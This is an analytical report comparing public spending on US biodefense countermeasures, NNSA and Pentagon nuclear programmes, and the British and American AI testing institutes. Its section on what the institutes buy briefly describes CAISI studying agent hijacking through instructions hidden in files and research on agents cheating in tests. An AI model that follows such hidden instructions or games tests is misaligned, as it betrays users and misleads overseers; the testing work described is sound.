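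In July 2026 the health department published ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which estimates that ASPR, NIH, CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) need $66.9 billion for countermeasures from 2025 to 2029. If funding stays at the level the president proposed for 2026, they will be short by $33.5 billion, about half of what they need.

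The $66.9 billion includes the $6.7 billion that Congress already provided for 2025 and a similar amount requested for 2026. The whole gap comes from 2027 through 2029, for which the agencies want $53.5 billion but would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat. BARDA accounts for 83% of the gap. Its part of the plan rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027.

The plan's baseline is also slightly out of date. It assumes $1.78 billion for BARDA's programmes (including BioShield and pandemic influenza) and $750 million for the stockpile in 2026, but Congress provided about $2.21 billion and $1 billion. Applying Congress's figures to the last three years would reduce the gap by about $2 billion, to roughly $31.5 billion.

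The agencies' definition of "need" is a more serious problem. ASPR states that the estimate is made "without regard to competing priorities", and each agency used its own method. NIH mostly took past spending and added inflation, which produced a gap of $0.3 billion. BARDA estimated the cost of addressing every threat on an official list and meeting national goals for influenza, and arrived at $27.9 billion. The difference comes at least partly from the methods, so it doesn't show that NIH is almost fully funded while BARDA is far behind.

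The estimate is too high in some places and too low in others. ASPR calls the NIH figures an overestimate, because NIH is changing its research priorities and the old budget category no longer fits. But the stockpile figures leave out some of what ASPR itself requires. ASPR reduced its estimates for an anthrax vaccine, a smallpox vaccine and two Ebola treatments because the earlier estimates didn't match past appropriations or what manufacturers can produce. The estimates of need therefore already partly reflect what Congress is likely to fund.

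Prashant Yadav, a specialist in countermeasure supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained instead that the budget lacks a cohesive plan. He was speaking to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre in Minnesota, for its article *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. He thinks responsibility is spread over several agencies, and that they have not set priorities for the likely case in which Congress provides less than they want. This criticism is fair, because a list of everything worth buying is of limited use to legislators who can fund only part of it.

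The multiyear budget, which is itemised and required by law, still helps in judging solvability, because it shows that specialists can name billions of dollars' worth of projects they would start if they had the money. It helps much less in judging neglectedness, for which the relevant figure is the roughly $6.7 billion a year that these four agencies already receive. ASPR writes that appropriations have never been enough to meet all the requirements, so a gap would have appeared in any year, however large the budget was. AI safety has no comparable official list of needs, and one drawn up in the same way would no doubt show a large gap too.

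### Money for the worst pandemics

The multiyear budget is more useful for showing which kinds of threat the agencies want to prepare for. The table lists the largest portfolios and those for particular agents. The last column is a judgement about a pandemic bad enough to threaten civilization, and is not part of ASPR's plan.

| Portfolio | Stated need, 2025–2029 | Relevance to the worst pandemics |
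|---|---:|---|
| Products that work against many threats | $22.46 billion | High, though it also covers chemical and radiological incidents |
| Pandemic influenza | $15.65 billion | High for influenza, partial for other viruses |
| Staff, trials support and stockpile operations | $8.93 billion | Mixed |
| Broad-spectrum antimicrobials | $4.46 billion | Limited, mostly drug-resistant bacteria |
| Ebola and related viruses | $2.95 billion | Limited |
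| Radiological and nuclear injuries | $2.42 billion | None |
| Smallpox | $2.26 billion | Some |
| Other viral families | $1.42 billion | High |
| Anthrax | $1.40 billion | Very low |
| Chemical injuries | $1.13 billion | None |
| Botulinum toxin | $0.36 billion | None |

Spending on anthrax and botulism most clearly has little bearing on such a pandemic. An attack with either could kill many people, but anthrax rarely spreads between people and botulism never does. Smallpox spending is harder to classify because the disease is contagious and few younger people have been vaccinated, although effective vaccines already exist. The stockpile is less suited to an engineered virus, because nobody can store a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

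By this reading, most of the stated need is relevant. ASPR assigns 65% of it to products for multiple threats and emerging diseases, and only 6% to anthrax, smallpox and botulism together. The money Congress provides is less flexible. BARDA may spend BioShield funds only on threats that Homeland Security has formally listed. The biological ones are anthrax, botulism, smallpox, plague, Ebola and a few others. BioShield has $850 million in 2026, 85 times the Disease X line. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because BARDA also pays for vaccine platforms and broad-spectrum drugs from its main budget. But ASPR writes that current funding does not let BARDA buy products for emerging diseases or support their late-stage development unless the work also serves a listed threat, pandemic influenza or a general capability.

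Doctors could use broad-spectrum antivirals against an unknown virus before anyone had designed a specific treatment. ASPR describes these drugs as under-represented among the products now in development. The plan would pay for more of them, along with vaccine platforms that manufacturers could adapt quickly and factories that could switch production in an emergency.

For early detection, the most relevant work is sequencing that can detect any pathogen in a sample, including unknown ones. The plan includes this sequencing and wastewater monitoring but doesn't list a separate cost for either. The closest figure is the 2023 crosscut's $635 million for surveillance and detection, which also covers surveillance for ordinary threats.

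Protective equipment would help against almost any airborne disease from the first day of an outbreak, before a vaccine was ready. The plan includes research, testing and training on this equipment at CDC, but lists the work within larger portfolios, again without a separate cost. These documents therefore don't give enough detail to calculate a budget for masks and respirators for a civilization-scale pandemic.

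The countermeasure budget has no separate portfolio for DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA check their customers and the sequences ordered, so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Because the budget is for medicines, this omission is unsurprising, and the government may still fund screening elsewhere. The size of the countermeasure budget is therefore a poor guide to how much effort goes into stopping an engineered pandemic before it starts. In the crosscut, work like screening would fall under the $264 million for prevention, along with everything else that has the same aim.

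In 2020, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, at $1.4 million. The American request for biodefense in 2023 was about 8,000 times as large. Ord's figure is for the convention as a whole, not the current budget of its support unit, a small Geneva office that helps member states run the treaty, but it gives the scale. The convention's budget is a poor measure of all biosecurity spending because it leaves out the diplomats, laboratory inspectors and health agencies that member states pay for themselves. Using it that way would make biosecurity look far more neglected than AI safety. It is better evidence that one cheap and dedicated part of the field can remain very small while the field's total runs to billions.

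## The United States nuclear security budget

The United States nuclear budget is easier to read than its biodefense budget because nuclear weapons work has a central agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is part of the Department of Energy. The NNSA maintains the warhead stockpile, supplies reactors and fuel to the Navy, and runs programmes against nuclear proliferation and terrorism. It requested $32.80 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. That is more than 200 times the 2022 estimate of $150 million for AI safety worldwide, but most of the requested money would pay for making and maintaining weapons.

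### What the request would pay for

The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists four accounts:

- $27.44 billion for Weapons Activities, which covers the design, production and upkeep of warheads
- $2.39 billion for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, which also covers counterterrorism
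- $2.39 billion for Naval Reactors
- $577 million for federal salaries and expenses

None of these accounts covers the safety of civil power plants, which a separate regulator oversees. Naval Reactors pays for ship propulsion, so any count of risk reduction can exclude it.

The nonproliferation account has five main parts. The largest, research on detecting foreign weapons production, diverted material and nuclear explosions, would get $819 million. Counterterrorism and incident response would get $686 million. Global Material Security, which protects nuclear and radioactive material abroad and helps catch smugglers, would get $391 million. Material Management and Minimization, which removes weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from civilian use, would get $266 million. Nonproliferation and Arms Control would get $214 million.

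Any of the lines in the table could serve as "the nuclear security budget", depending on what an analyst wants to measure.

| What the analyst counts | Request, fiscal 2027 | Multiple of the 2022 AI safety estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of NNSA | $32.80 billion | 219 |
| Weapons Activities | $27.44 billion | 183 |
| Nonproliferation and counterterrorism | $2.39 billion | 16 |
| Nonproliferation programmes only | $1.69 billion | 11 |
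| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | $0.21 billion | 1.4 |

The top line is 153 times the bottom one. Both come from the same agency in the same year, so the difference depends entirely on what is counted as nuclear security.

Nonproliferation and Arms Control is the budget line most closely related to preventing war between nuclear powers. Its staff also review export applications, support agreements on civil nuclear trade, and develop tools for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The $214 million is therefore an upper limit on its spending on arms control between nuclear powers. That full amount is six or seven times what donors give to the whole nuclear field.

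The $2.39 billion account is a reasonable starting point for counting dedicated spending, although some of its work has other aims. Material Management and Minimization also works on producing uranium fuel for new types of reactor, and the incident response teams provide security at events such as the 2026 World Cup. Someone worried mainly about nuclear war would exclude counterterrorism and most of the work on guarding material. That leaves arms control and some of the detection research, a total of between $214 million and about $1 billion. The bottom of that range is below the highest 2022 estimate for AI safety, $300 million, so on this narrow definition AI safety is no longer clearly the more neglected field, at least before counting spending on diplomats and by the Pentagon and other countries.

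### The proposed cuts

NNSA's 2027 nonproliferation request can be read as a 1% increase over 2026, as NNSA presents it, or as a 1% cut. The tables in NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* show that the increase leaves out $49 million from earlier years that the agency also put towards the account in 2026. With that money included, the programmes had $2.416 billion to spend in 2026, $26 million more than the 2027 request.

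The larger change is within the account, where money would move from nonproliferation to counterterrorism. Funding for Global Material Security would fall 26%, from $525 million to $391 million, and funding for Material Management and Minimization would fall 19%, from $328 million to $266 million. (NNSA's table lists the second cut as 22%, but its dollar figures give 19%.) Funding for counterterrorism and incident response would rise 29%.

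NNSA says Congress gave Global Material Security more than the agency requested in 2026, and that the programme can keep spending the extra money. That could explain one year of lower funding, but not the later years in NNSA's plan, which gives the programme $398 million in 2028 and $423 million in 2031. The 2031 figure is still almost a fifth below the 2026 level, before adjusting for inflation.

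The cut to Material Management and Minimization has two causes. First, NNSA is moving some facility operations into plutonium production for warheads, so part of the money reappears under Weapons Activities. This transfer is mostly an accounting change for taxpayers, but it would lower a count of dedicated spending and raise the weapons total. Second, an executive order of May 2025 halted a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. Ending that programme gives up a real reduction in risk, if surplus plutonium is safer once diluted and buried.

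Weapons Activities would grow by 35%, or by 13% if the 2026 total includes the extra $3.89 billion that a 2025 law gave the account. NNSA expected to commit most of that money during 2026.

### What Congress has enacted

None of these cuts had become law by mid-November 2026. The most recent full-year appropriation covers fiscal 2026, and President Trump signed it on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Congress passed no regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 before that year began, and the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that the law keeps military construction largely at 2026 levels. If NNSA is on similar terms, Global Material Security is currently funded at about $525 million a year, a third more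 than the agency requested.

The bills in progress differ on nonproliferation. The armed services committees of both chambers would authorize the full $2.39 billion that NNSA requested, but authorization only permits spending, and the money comes from appropriations bills. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $2.08 billion, 13% less than the request and 12% less than in 2026. The same bill would increase funding for Weapons Activities to $22.07 billion, which is 8% more than the regular 2026 appropriation but 20% less than the request.

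The committee wrote that its nonproliferation cuts were meant "to reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States". House Appropriations Committee Democrats replied that the bill would leave Americans more vulnerable to nuclear threats. The Republican argument is fair for a country that can afford its own guards and detectors. It is weaker for one that can't or won't pay for them, because thieves can carry stolen material across a border and the target may be another country.

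The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted the text of its energy bill in November. The bill would give NNSA more than the House bill would, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, but a larger total would not necessarily reverse the cuts to nonproliferation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), the committee's chair had not announced by 17 November whether or when members would debate its bills.

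### The Pentagon's share

NNSA makes the warheads, and the Pentagon buys the submarines, missiles and bombers that carry them. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026), an article in Arms Control Today, puts the Pentagon's nuclear request for 2027 at $71.4 billion, up 15% from the previous year's request. The largest item is $16.1 billion for Columbia-class submarines. The B-21 bomber would get $6.1 billion, the Sentinel land-based missile $4.6 billion and a life extension for the Trident submarine missile $3.9 billion.

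The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) puts the two departments' combined weapons request at $98 billion, about 460 times the Nonproliferation and Arms Control line. That total excludes the $85.8 billion requested for missile defence. An analyst who believes interceptors reduce the harm from a nuclear attack could include this money and nearly double the broad count, although much of it is for defence against shorter-range missiles.

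The Pentagon also runs a programme mainly to reduce threats, Cooperative Threat Reduction, which began in the 1990s by helping former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Liang reports that its budget would fall 22% to $221 million, with most of the cut coming from its biological work. That work, then called Cooperative Biological Engagement, was the largest item in Sell and Watson's count of dedicated biodefense spending. An analyst comparing nuclear security with biosecurity has to split the programme's budget between them, or the same dollars will make both look less neglected.

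### International bodies and diplomats

The international organisations that monitor nuclear activity have small budgets compared with any of these. The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards, its inspection and monitoring work, was around €150 million a year in the early 2020s. The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions had about $130 million a year. These figures are rounded and some years old, but even if both budgets had since grown by half, together they would be less than 2% of NNSA's request.

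Adding these budgets in full to the American total would count some American money twice. The United States pays roughly a quarter of the cost of both organisations, and NNSA also develops technology for IAEA inspectors.

The State Department leads arms-control negotiations, and its main cost is salaries. It reorganised and cut staff in 2025, so older headcounts for its arms-control offices are a poor guide to their present size. Their cost is probably still small compared with spending on weapons. For example, 200 officials at $250,000 each (both numbers invented for illustration) would cost $50 million a year, about 0.3% of the request for Columbia submarines.

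Dollar totals are a poor measure of work on arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and cost very little to operate. It expired in February 2026, but no budget line fell as a result, and NNSA's request for Nonproliferation and Arms Control is 1% higher than in 2026. A spending count would therefore not reflect the loss of one of the main limits on the two largest arsenals.

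### Whether weapons spending reduces the risk

Nuclear security is one of the best-funded causes in the world if weapons spending makes nuclear war less likely. Otherwise, most of the $98 billion either has no bearing on how neglected nuclear security is or makes the problem worse.

NNSA argues that its stockpile work provides deterrence, because an adversary that expects devastating retaliation has little reason to attack, and allies that trust American protection have less reason to build weapons of their own. The agency says the work's purpose is to "deter the nation’s adversaries and assure our allies". According to the Congressional Research Service, Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, told Congress that the aim was to field new capabilities "on a timeline that influences adversaries' decisions". House Republicans likewise list stockpile modernisation as a way to strengthen national security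 in the House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

The historical evidence on whether nuclear deterrence works is hard to interpret because there is no world without nuclear arsenals for comparison. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence could explain this, but so could luck.

Even someone who believes the arsenal deters attack need not count the whole budget as spending on safety. A country that already has thousands of warheads doesn't become twice as safe by spending twice as much. Defenders of the budget can reply that a good part of the money maintains the existing deterrent, because submarines and missiles wear out. That is a reasonable argument for replacing old equipment, but a weaker one for larger forces or new types of weapon.

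The effect probably also differs between weapons. An enemy can't easily find a submarine at sea, so a president who relies on submarines has less need to launch quickly when a warning appears. Silo-based missiles have known locations, so a president might feel pressed to fire them before incoming warheads arrive. On this reasoning, some of the $16.1 billion for Columbia-class submarines reduces the risk of a hasty launch, while the $4.6 billion for Sentinel missiles may preserve or increase it. Supporters of silos answer that an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them all, which makes a surprise attack less attractive. Both effects are plausible, but analysts have no figure for either that they could use to weight the spending.

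#### Guards, convoys and command systems

Two budget lines within Weapons Activities have a stronger case for being counted as risk reduction. Defense Nuclear Security, at $1.31 billion, pays for guarding the laboratories and plants where NNSA keeps weapons and fissile material. The Secure Transportation Asset, at $587 million, pays for moving the weapons and material by road under armed guard. Together they make up 7% of the weapons account. Without this protection, the risk of theft would rise, so a broad count should include both lines.

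But this spending mainly offsets a danger that the weapons programme itself creates. If NNSA opens a new plutonium facility and hires guards for it, security spending goes up without making anyone safer than before the facility opened. Theft could also lead to a terrible explosion in one city, but writers on catastrophic risk worry most about a war involving hundreds or thousands of warheads. A quality-adjusted count would probably give these budget lines modest weight.

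The $6.46 billion for Stockpile Management also includes some safety work. NNSA plans to develop and deploy a new system for managing the codes that control the use of weapons, and it has a separate effort to prevent tampering with warheads or the factories that make them. Both reduce the chance of unauthorized use, but a count of dedicated spending based on the main budget lines will miss them.

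Command and control covers the satellites, aircraft and radio links that detect an attack and carry a president's orders. Liang lists four large requests:

- $1.5 billion for two missile-warning satellites
- $2.0 billion for a new satellite communications network
- $2.2 billion for an airborne command post
- $1.9 billion for aircraft that relay orders to submarines

These add up to $7.6 billion, more than three times the entire nonproliferation account. Including them would quadruple the nuclear total.

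Warning satellites are the clearest case, because they guard against a launch on a false alarm. The other three are more ambiguous. A president who is sure that orders will get through even after an attack can wait, but the same equipment would help a military fight a long nuclear war. The 2027 request would also end funding for two polar-orbit warning satellites, which see the far north better than satellites above the equator. The Senate's draft defence bill includes $520 million for the polar programme, so Congress may keep the funding. Readers would not see this choice in a single total for command and control.

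#### New warheads and arms racing

Critics of the budget argue that much of the new money would increase nuclear danger. *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the increase for nuclear weapons under the heading "The Ugly". It cites $99.8 million for feasibility studies of new weapon designs, one of which experts believe is for destroying deeply buried bunkers. The Pentagon is requesting another $91.6 million to design a delivery system for such a weapon.

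These sums are a tiny part of a $98 billion total, but design studies can lead to far larger commitments. The W93, a new submarine warhead, would get $1.1 billion in 2027, and FAS notes projections of multi-billion-dollar costs by 2031. A Senate defence bill would also allow up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

Opponents fear that a bunker-busting weapon would make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, because they could imagine a limited strike. Supporters would say that enemy leaders who feel safe underground are harder to deter. The two sides disagree about whether the weapon would raise or lower the risk of nuclear use, which can't be settled from budget documents.

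Production of plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, is a better test of whether the United States is replacing old weapons or preparing for more. The law requires NNSA to develop the capacity to make 80 pits a year, which the agency plans to reach as close to 2030 as possible. FAS cites a newer goal of 100 a year by 2028, and a House defence bill would require at least 180 a year by 2050. Replacing the cores of all the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile would take about 46 years at 80 pits a year, which looks like maintenance. At 180 a year it would take about 21 years, which leaves much more room for expansion.

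The end of New START makes this more important. While the treaty's limits held, new weapons could replace old ones but could not raise the number deployed. Officials are now discussing larger forces. According to Liang, a Pentagon official told Congress that the Navy may buy 15 Columbia submarines instead of the planned 12, and that the Air Force will buy more nuclear cruise missiles. The head of US Strategic Command wants more bombers. The treaty's expiry may not have caused these plans, but its limits would have restricted some of them.

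To count as arms racing, spending also has to provoke a response from rivals. Russia and China have their own reasons to build weapons, and it is hard to tell which weapons they would not have built if the United States had spent less. The case that spending does harm is strongest for additional weapons or new kinds of weapons, and weakest for replacing an old submarine with a new one.

### Should harmful spending be subtracted?

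If some of this money increases nuclear risk, an analyst might count it as negative. The nonproliferation account, warhead security, secure transport and the four command-and-control programmes total $11.9 billion. The remaining weapons spending is about $89 billion, assuming the Pentagon's nuclear total includes those four programmes. If each of the remaining dollars did 13% as much harm as a dollar of the $11.9 billion does good, the two would cancel out. If they did more harm than that, net American spending on reducing nuclear risk would be negative.

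That result shows how much depends on an unmeasured weight, but it makes no sense as a measure of neglectedness. The formula divides by the resources a field already has, so the apparent value of an extra dollar grows without limit as the total approaches zero, and the percentage increase is negative when the total is below zero. Another agency's spending on missiles doesn't make a dollar for nonproliferation useless or harmful.

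Harmful weapons spending is better left out of the nuclear security total, just as spending on more capable AI models is left out of the AI safety total. Subtracting warhead spending from nuclear security would mean also subtracting model development from AI safety, which would put AI safety's total far below zero.

The $11.9 billion alone is about 80 times the 2022 estimate for AI safety. Counting only the nonproliferation account reduces the ratio to 16. The ratios someone could defend range from close to 1, if they are interested only in arms control between nuclear powers, to above 600, if they accept the full argument for deterrence.

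## The British and American AI institutes

Much of the government money missing from the 2022 estimates of AI safety spending goes to two institutes that the British and American governments set up in 2023 to test advanced AI models. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names, which are now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in America. Together the institutes receive roughly $100 million a year, more than four-fifths of it from Britain.

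### AISI's budget

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans to 2030, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. At the rate of about $1.34 to the pound in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, these amounts are about $88 million and $80 million.

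A footnote in the plans describes the funding as "planned activity to maintain current operations", but £60 million is 9% less than £66 million. With inflation at 2%, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 money, roughly a sixth less than £66 million. DSIT warns that all its figures are only a guide because it may move money between years and programmes.

The October 2026 Budget includes another £120 million for AISI, which HM Treasury announced a few days early in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives a yearly amount for research on AI and jobs but a single sum for AISI, so the £120 million is presumably a total for several years. If AISI receives all of it by March 2030, its funding over the four years will rise from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million ($121 million) a year.

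The same Budget provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) go rogue.

### Why CAISI's budget is $10 million or $15 million

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with up to $10 million of that for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. CAISI received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

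The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding at $15 million. This includes $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, because the loan covers both fiscal 2025 and 2026. Officials approved the loan before CAISI had its present name, and for a narrower purpose: evaluating AI models and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. The think tank counts the loan because CAISI does that work anyway.

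That is a fair estimate of what CAISI could spend in 2026, but not of what it can spend in later years. The loan period ended at the end of September 2026, and Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that the current stopgap law keeps agencies at 2026 funding levels. CAISI therefore has at most $10 million a year, plus anything left from the loan. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the White House has already sent Congress its requests for another stopgap.

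The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would give CAISI $27 million. The Institute for Progress breaks this down into an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. CAISI can't count on the increase until Congress passes a full-year spending bill or makes an exception in a stopgap spending bill.

### The estimate of $84 million

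The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it, mainly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The think tank sorted these tasks into four groups and estimated the staff each would need, after talking to organisations that test AI models and looking at staffing levels at AISI:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
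- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the tests
- $10.2 million to share findings, shape international standards and work with industry
- $3.5 million to bring technical experts into government

These add up to $52 million. The other $32 million is for managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and compute. Each employee costs about $350,000, which is a senior civil servant's salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. The think tank adds 10% to the staff bill for overheads, then 10% of the result for contracts and grants and 8% for compute.

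Applied to the $84 million estimate, these percentages imply about 185 staff and just under $6 million for compute. Most of the money is for staff pay, so the estimate will be too low if testing comes to need far more computing power. The think tank also estimated that a smaller centre would cost $26 million, close to the president's request. That centre would run basic tests but leave many of the secondary tasks undone.

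Like ASPR's multiyear budget for medical countermeasures, the $84 million is an estimate of what a list of tasks would cost. Its closeness to AISI's $88 million is weak support for the estimate, because AISI's staffing was one of the inputs. The Institute for Progress is also campaigning for a larger budget, and signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asking Congress to go above the $55 million and the $10 million.

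The think tank writes that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on AISI. That figure looks too high. Britain's government spends roughly £1.3 trillion a year and the US federal government about $7 trillion, so the equivalent would be nearer $350 million.

### What became of the $100 million

The proposal for $100 million a year comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would also override more state AI laws than most Democrats would accept. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, this left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors had not introduced it by the summer of 2026.

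Obernolte put the part on CAISI into a separate bill. It would write the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

Accounts of that meeting differ. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. FedScoop gives the same account. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that a procedural rule blocked amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because House appropriators had capped the bill at $20 million. Both accounts could be partly true, since the cap would explain why Obernolte gave up an increase he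 wanted.

He raised the idea again at a hearing in July, saying CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could use more resources. But even the $20 million would only be authorized, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

The Institute for Progress suggests that officials could act without waiting for Congress, because about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. This may be difficult, because Congress's instruction for 2026 caps CAISI at $10 million and the spending law also limits how agencies can move money between programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ. The account may also shrink. The House's 2027 bill has $725 million for NIST research outside local projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, and $84 million for CAISI would take more than a tenth of that.

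### What the money buys

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. It tests leading models before and after release, and companies give it early access. CAISI does similar testing with less than a third of AISI's staff, according to Transformer.

Testers try a model with several versions of its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, to find the most it can do, because its performance depends partly on that software. According to the Institute for Progress, they don't rely on the score alone but also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, got there by brute force or failed because the test was faulty.

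Some of the work is research on testing methods. CAISI built a replica of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models (NIST, 2026). It uses the replica to study hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Another CAISI system searches for attacks and gradually improves them, which lets testers measure how much effort it takes to break each model. Standard benchmarks often overstate how secure models are against an attacker who adapts.

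Grants are a smaller part of the British effort. The AI Security Institute says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million for outside researchers. Some of that may come from partners and the rest from the institute's £66 million budget, so adding the full amount to the budget could count some money twice.

AISI's largest non-cash benefit is priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded compute, which it shares with other users. That is over 20 times AISI's yearly budget, so the money for the machines must come from elsewhere. If AISI used 2% of the capacity and the machines lasted five years (both numbers are invented), its share would be worth £6 million a year.

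CAISI also gets help that its budget doesn't show. It leads a task force of specialists from the departments of energy, defence and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, with expertise in subjects such as biological weapons. Their agencies presumably pay their salaries, so $15 million understates what the US government spends on testing AI.

### How much of it is safety work

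Nearly all of AISI's budget belongs in a count of dedicated AI safety spending. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they gave more weight to crime and national security and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This brought its remit closer to the scope of the 2023 tally of AI safety spending, which left out work on fairness and disinformation.

The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. None of them is about promoting AI. Someone worried only about systems escaping human control might count just alignment, control and autonomy. If the institute split its money equally among the seven areas, those three would get £28 million ($38 million), but it may well divide the money differently.

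CAISI is harder to classify. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and NIST now lists five focus areas:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two of CAISI's stated purposes are about reducing risk, and protecting American AI is partly a way to keep a commercial and military lead. Judged by these purposes, CAISI belongs in the broad count, not the dedicated one.

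CAISI's work is closer to AISI's than the list suggests. It tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and has published research on how agents cheat in tests. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte says the centre has had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. But CAISI also checks whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives, and Kratsios wants it to concentrate on standards that help AI spread across industries.

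A quality-adjusted count might discount CAISI further for lack of influence. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. It adds that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The lack of CAISI findings in those documents is weak evidence, because its agreements with companies allow it to share results confidentially. The halt in publication is more serious, because it keeps outsiders from learning from CAISI's tests.

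### Other public money

Counting everything described as AI security in Britain's October Budget would make AI safety look much better funded than it is. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, puts the amount at more than £415 million. The total includes £120 million for AISI, £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds cyber vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield".

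The last two would use AI to defend computer networks against any attacker, human or AI. The biosecurity money would pay for AI tools to detect outbreaks, along with disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, so it belongs in the biosecurity total. Adding the £40 million agentic security unit to techUK's figure brings the total to £455 million, of which only £160 million, about a third, is for risks from AI systems themselves.

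Counting spending by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) raises a similar problem. DSIT gave ARIA £184 million for 2025/26, nearly three times AISI's budget, but ARIA funds research in many fields. Its main safety programme is Safeguarded AI, which funds research into mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave. ARIA originally committed £59 million to the programme, or about £15 million ($20 million) a year if it lasts four years.

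Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, about US$7 million a year. When the European Commission launched its AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff. One of the office's five units deals with AI safety, and the others enforce the EU's AI law, fund research and promote the use of AI. At an assumed $175,000 per person, the whole office would cost about $25 million a year and an average-sized unit $5 million.

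American science grants add little for 2026. The National Science Foundation's safety programme covered only 2023 and 2024. The foundation has $30 million in 2026 for a pilot that gives academics access to computing power and data, which Obernolte says they need to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". Most of them will presumably use these resources for other research, so the table leaves out the $30 million.

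| Public spending per year, in $ million | Dedicated count | Broad count |
|---|---:|---:|
| AISI, 2025/26 | 88 | 88 |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, with half the loan | 0 | 15 |
| Other AI research at NIST, fiscal 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| ARIA, Canada and the EU (rough) | 32 | 52 |
| Subtotal | 120 | 200 |

Moving CAISI into the dedicated count would raise that subtotal by only an eighth, to $135 million, so the doubt its name raises about its purpose makes little difference. The row for ARIA, Canada and the EU could easily be wrong by half, because it relies on 2024 plans and assumed costs. The table also omits the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and elsewhere, and any spending by China, so both subtotals are probably too low.

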